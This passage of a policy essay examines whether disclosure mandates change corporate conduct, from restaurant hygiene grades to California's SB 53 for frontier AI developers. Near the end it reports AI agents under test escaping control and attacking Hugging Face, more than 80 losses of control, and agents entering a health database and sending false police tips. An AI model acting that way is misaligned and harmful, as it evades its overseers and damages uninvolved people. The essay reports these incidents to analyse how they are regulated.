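The Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes its index will influence companies through reputation as well as sales, offsetting competitive pressure by making their practices visible and comparable. Meta rose from a D to a D+ after publishing a fuller safety policy. But Google DeepMind and Meta abandoned their promises to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs depend on what competitors do. Tegmark doesn't expect ratings to be enough. He told Krishan that developers feel trapped in the race and that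 the only solution is "binding safety standards on everyone".

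## Do disclosure mandates change what companies do?

A disclosure mandate legally requires a company to publish specified information. It changes the company's conduct only if someone reads the information, cares about it, and can make it more expensive for the company to continue as before than to change. Governments have imposed such mandates on restaurants, hospitals, chemical plants and electronics makers, and California has had one for AI developers since January 2026.

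### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within about two months Los Angeles County had introduced cards that display a restaurant's latest hygiene grade by the entrance. An A means at least 90 points out of 100, a B 80 to 89, and a C 70 to 79. Each city in the county decided whether to make the cards compulsory, so the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie could compare restaurants that had to post a grade with those that could choose.

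"The Effect of Information on Product Quality" (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied Los Angeles County's introduction of hygiene grade cards, which restaurants display in their windows. It found that inspection scores rose by about four points where the cards were compulsory and by slightly less where they were voluntary. Revenue rose by nearly 6% at restaurants with an A, barely changed at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

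The hospital figure mattered most because inspectors set the scores, and an inspector who knows that an 89 will cost the owner money may find a reason to make it a 90. Hospital admissions aren't subject to that bias. In 2019, however, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader used better data to show that the cards probably didn't cause the fall in illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so cases were going to fall anyway. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading saw the same drop.

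Diners had reason to care about the restaurant grade cards, since they are the ones who get sick, and they changed where they ate in response. It is less clear that kitchens became cleaner. Ho had found earlier that in San Diego, which had graded restaurants for decades, almost every restaurant had an A.

### Surgeons who chose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing coronary bypass death rates for individual hospitals and surgeons. New York's rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, and supporters credited the publication of the rates.

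David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite suspected that surgeons had changed which patients they operated on as well as how they operated. In a 2003 paper, they used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They followed everyone who had a heart attack, including people who never had an operation, because surgeons can't improve that group's results by turning patients away. After the report cards came out, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before surgery than the national trend would predict. Heart-attack patients there as a whole cost more to treat and did worse, especially the sickest.

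Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients with a 2% risk of dying in surgery and 10 very ill ones with a 20% risk. If he operates on all of them, 3.8 would be expected to die. If he refuses the very ill patients, his death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%. But if 40% of those ten die without the operation, expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 5.8.

Both states adjusted their figures for severity, but a surgeon can see signs of frailty that a formula leaves out. In a Pennsylvania survey published in 1996, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill. The report cards did make very ill patients more likely to go to hospitals suited to them, and Dranove and his co-authors limited their verdict to the short run. Still, disclosure failed at the last step, because surgeons found it easier to refuse patients than to improve. The harm fell on the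 people they turned away, who never became their patients.

### Toxic releases

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Two years later the US Congress required factories to report their annual releases of each of about 300 toxic chemicals. The government published the first Toxics Release Inventory in June 1989. It was useful to neighbours, reporters and investors, but of little use to someone buying paint or plastic.

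James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day of its release. Shareholders may have sold without caring about the neighbours, because they expected clean-up bills, lawsuits or stricter regulation. All of these raise k, the share of the harm that a company expects to pay for. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most then cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

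Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, but the true size of the decline is disputed. Factories could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method could lower the reported figure even if pollution stayed the same. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with the government's air monitors and found that the monitors didn't always show the large drops that factories reported. The figures for lead and nitric acid also had suspicious digit patterns. Plants that used less than a threshold amount of a chemical could stop reporting it, even if they still released some, and Lori Bennear estimated that this might account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

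Other laws were also at work, notably the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which regulated many of the same chemicals. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer found that house prices in Massachusetts hardly reacted to the inventory, so neighbours may not have been the readers who influenced companies most. Publication probably hurt some heavy polluters enough to make them act, mostly because investors feared what governments and courts would do next. That is encouraging for non-customers, who can seldom put pressure on a company by taking their business elsewhere.

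### Minerals from Congo

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress used disclosure to try to protect people much further from the buyer. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo were taking money from mines, so the act required companies listed in the United States to investigate whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold came from Congo or its neighbours, and to publish what they found.

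The US Government Accountability Office estimated that about two-thirds of the companies that filed the first reports, in 2014, had been unable to determine where their minerals came from. There may be half a dozen firms between a phone maker and a mine, and smelters mix ore from many places.

The sanction also failed. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that forcing a company to declare that its products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free" violated its freedom of speech. That phrase was the part of the disclosure a shopper might have understood. In 2017 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rule, said they wouldn't recommend action against companies that skipped the most demanding part of the investigation.

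Some companies did change, but often by avoiding the region. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found that armed groups near the affected mines looted civilians more often after the law passed. Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea found that infant deaths rose sharply in nearby villages, probably because families had lost income from mining. Congo's government had also banned mining in the area for six months, and the researchers can't fully separate the effects of the ban from those of the American law. The Enough Project, which had campaigned for the law, reported in 2014 that armed groups had left about two-thirds of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in its survey, but in 2024 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo.

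### What AI developers must publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the law's other main parts as reports on new models, reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.

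| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public gets | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same | A summary of the data used for training |
| Only officials get | Incident reports, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Incident reports within 72 hours | Technical documents on request; risk and incident reports on the most powerful models |
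| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 |

The EU also requires developers to give technical information to businesses that build products on their models. Most leading developers, though not Meta, have signed a voluntary code that spells out how to comply. Under the code, they send their full safety frameworks to the European Commission and publish summaries only where needed to reduce risk.

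Much information stays secret under SB 53. If a company explains why, it may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The public can't request the incident reports. From 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary, but the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that it will be anonymised and aggregated. If the government had published the Toxics Release Inventory this way, investors in 1989 would have learned only the total toxic releases for American industry, and could not have told which companies' shares to sell.

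The state laws also cover only very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Loss of control over a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model is reportable if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers without hurting anyone may fall outside both definitions, and fraud with a cloned voice certainly does.

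### Will the state laws survive?

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state attempts to regulate the most advanced AI models. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some of these laws may be invalidated as a result. But the order can't override a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

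A bipartisan House draft would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullis (2026) surveys it along with dozens of other proposals in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. No federal law had displaced SB 53 by early December. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the new Democratic Congress could pass a national standard.

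State disclosure laws are becoming more uniform. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

The courts may be a bigger threat. xAI has sued over a separate California law that requires developers to describe their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The case is now on appeal, and the Open Markets Institute, which supports the law, expects the result to influence transparency rules across the country. A ruling that California can't compel such statements could undo AI disclosure requirements, as the 2014 decision undid the conflict-minerals label.

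### Promises a company writes for itself

SB 53 leaves the content of a safety framework largely to the developer. Twelve companies had already published or updated one in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), mostly without being legally required to. The law's main addition is that a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own rules.

The first dispute began within six weeks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

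The second, more straightforward dispute concerns a framework OpenAI published in May. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the documents for the next three major releases, up to GPT-6 Astra in September, contained no such tiers. OpenAI had assessed the later models under an older internal framework, but the Midas Project points out that the older one doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. Neither complaint is known to have led to a fine.

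Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that AI developers set their own terms, saying it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". That invites developers to respond as the surgeons did. A company breaks the law if it promises four risk ratings and delivers none, but not if it never promised them, even though its models may be no safer. SB 53 requires a framework to address certain subjects, so a developer can't leave it blank, but a lawyer who has read about these disputes will advise the next developer to keep it vague.

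The $1 million fine is also small. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns that much in under an hour, and could easily lose more by delaying a launch by a day to finish a risk assessment. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue, which is large enough to concern its board.

### The hack that OpenAI heard about from its victim

A company can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed, even under a mandate. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only later, from Hugging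 Face.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. But a company's published promises can still help the state prove its case, even if no customer reads them. California argues that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, and that these assurances were misleading because the company broke its own policies.

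The dispute also shows how little a company may reveal voluntarily. The state had already served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. The state says it instead received material that included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet tested these allegations. If the figure is right, a government with the power to demand answers learned something that no buyer, rating organisation or reader of OpenAI's published reports could have learned.

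In the announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the department objects that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This is the problem Pigou described, in which a company's activity imposes costs on other people.

### Openness without a mandate

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they publish about topics such as training data, risk and economic impact. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

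Part of the fall comes from changes in the test. The 2025 edition replaced many of the original questions and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies scored in both years also did much worse. Meta fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The index came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law works. The lower scores do suggest that developers won't reliably become more open on their own.

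Transparency scores vary widely between companies. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM at the top. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the four companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more open than the other nine, and scored about five times as many points on questions about how they built their models. Four companies are too few to prove much, but the difference suggests that buyers can get information out of developers when they need it for themselves. Business customers have reason to ask about training data because they could end up in a copyright dispute over it.

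### Readers with power

SB 53 gives buyers something new to read. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, advises businesses in *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* to check the published frameworks before choosing a supplier. A bank might do this to satisfy its own regulator. It would learn how the developer plans to prevent a catastrophe, but very little about fraud or harassment. The EU's documents for businesses are more useful to a buyer because they explain what a model can and can't do, but that information mainly protects the buyer.

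California's law makes more sense as a way to inform the state. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see its purpose as producing evidence that governments can act on, with officials checking what companies tell them. They think California still needs better ways to test those claims and fuller reports of serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends disclosure as the right starting point, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. That is reasonable as long as somebody acts on the evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission collected conflict-minerals reports for years without making Congo safer.

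Employees often know about a danger before any official does. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, but late amendments narrowed this group to those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents (Winshell 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). An engineer on another team who finds the same problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal acts, even though much reckless conduct in AI is legal.

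The press and nonprofits have so far been the most active readers of companies' disclosures. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's promises with its releases, and Fortune reported the findings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in the nonprofits' suit against five AI companies, drew on reports by the New York Times, the BBC and ABC News about AI agents that had entered an Australian health database and sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Most of these readers can only embarrass a company or ask a judge to intervene, but they can do so on behalf of people who don't know they were affected.

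Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek a fine, so the law would lose most of its force under an attorney general who wasn't interested, as the conflict-minerals rule did when the commission's staff lost interest. By contrast, the law behind the Toxics Release Inventory lets citizens sue a factory that fails to report. Federal pressure could also make California less willing to enforce SB 53. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were preparing in October to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework set out by President Trump, even as federal and state investigations grew.

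Strangers are therefore more likely to be protected by the parts of these laws that inform regulators and courts than by the parts that customers might read. Regulators can investigate a company named in an incident report, and plaintiffs can use a broken promise to support a lawsuit, whether or not buyers care. Two changes would strengthen this protection with little added burden on honest developers. California could name the companies in its yearly summary of incidents, so that investors and insurers could react, and it could require a report whenever a model breaks into an outsider's systems, even if nobody is hurt. Neither change would help the mother in the voice-cloning case, because her loss is far too small for SB 53 to cover and the fraudster probably used a company that is also too small.
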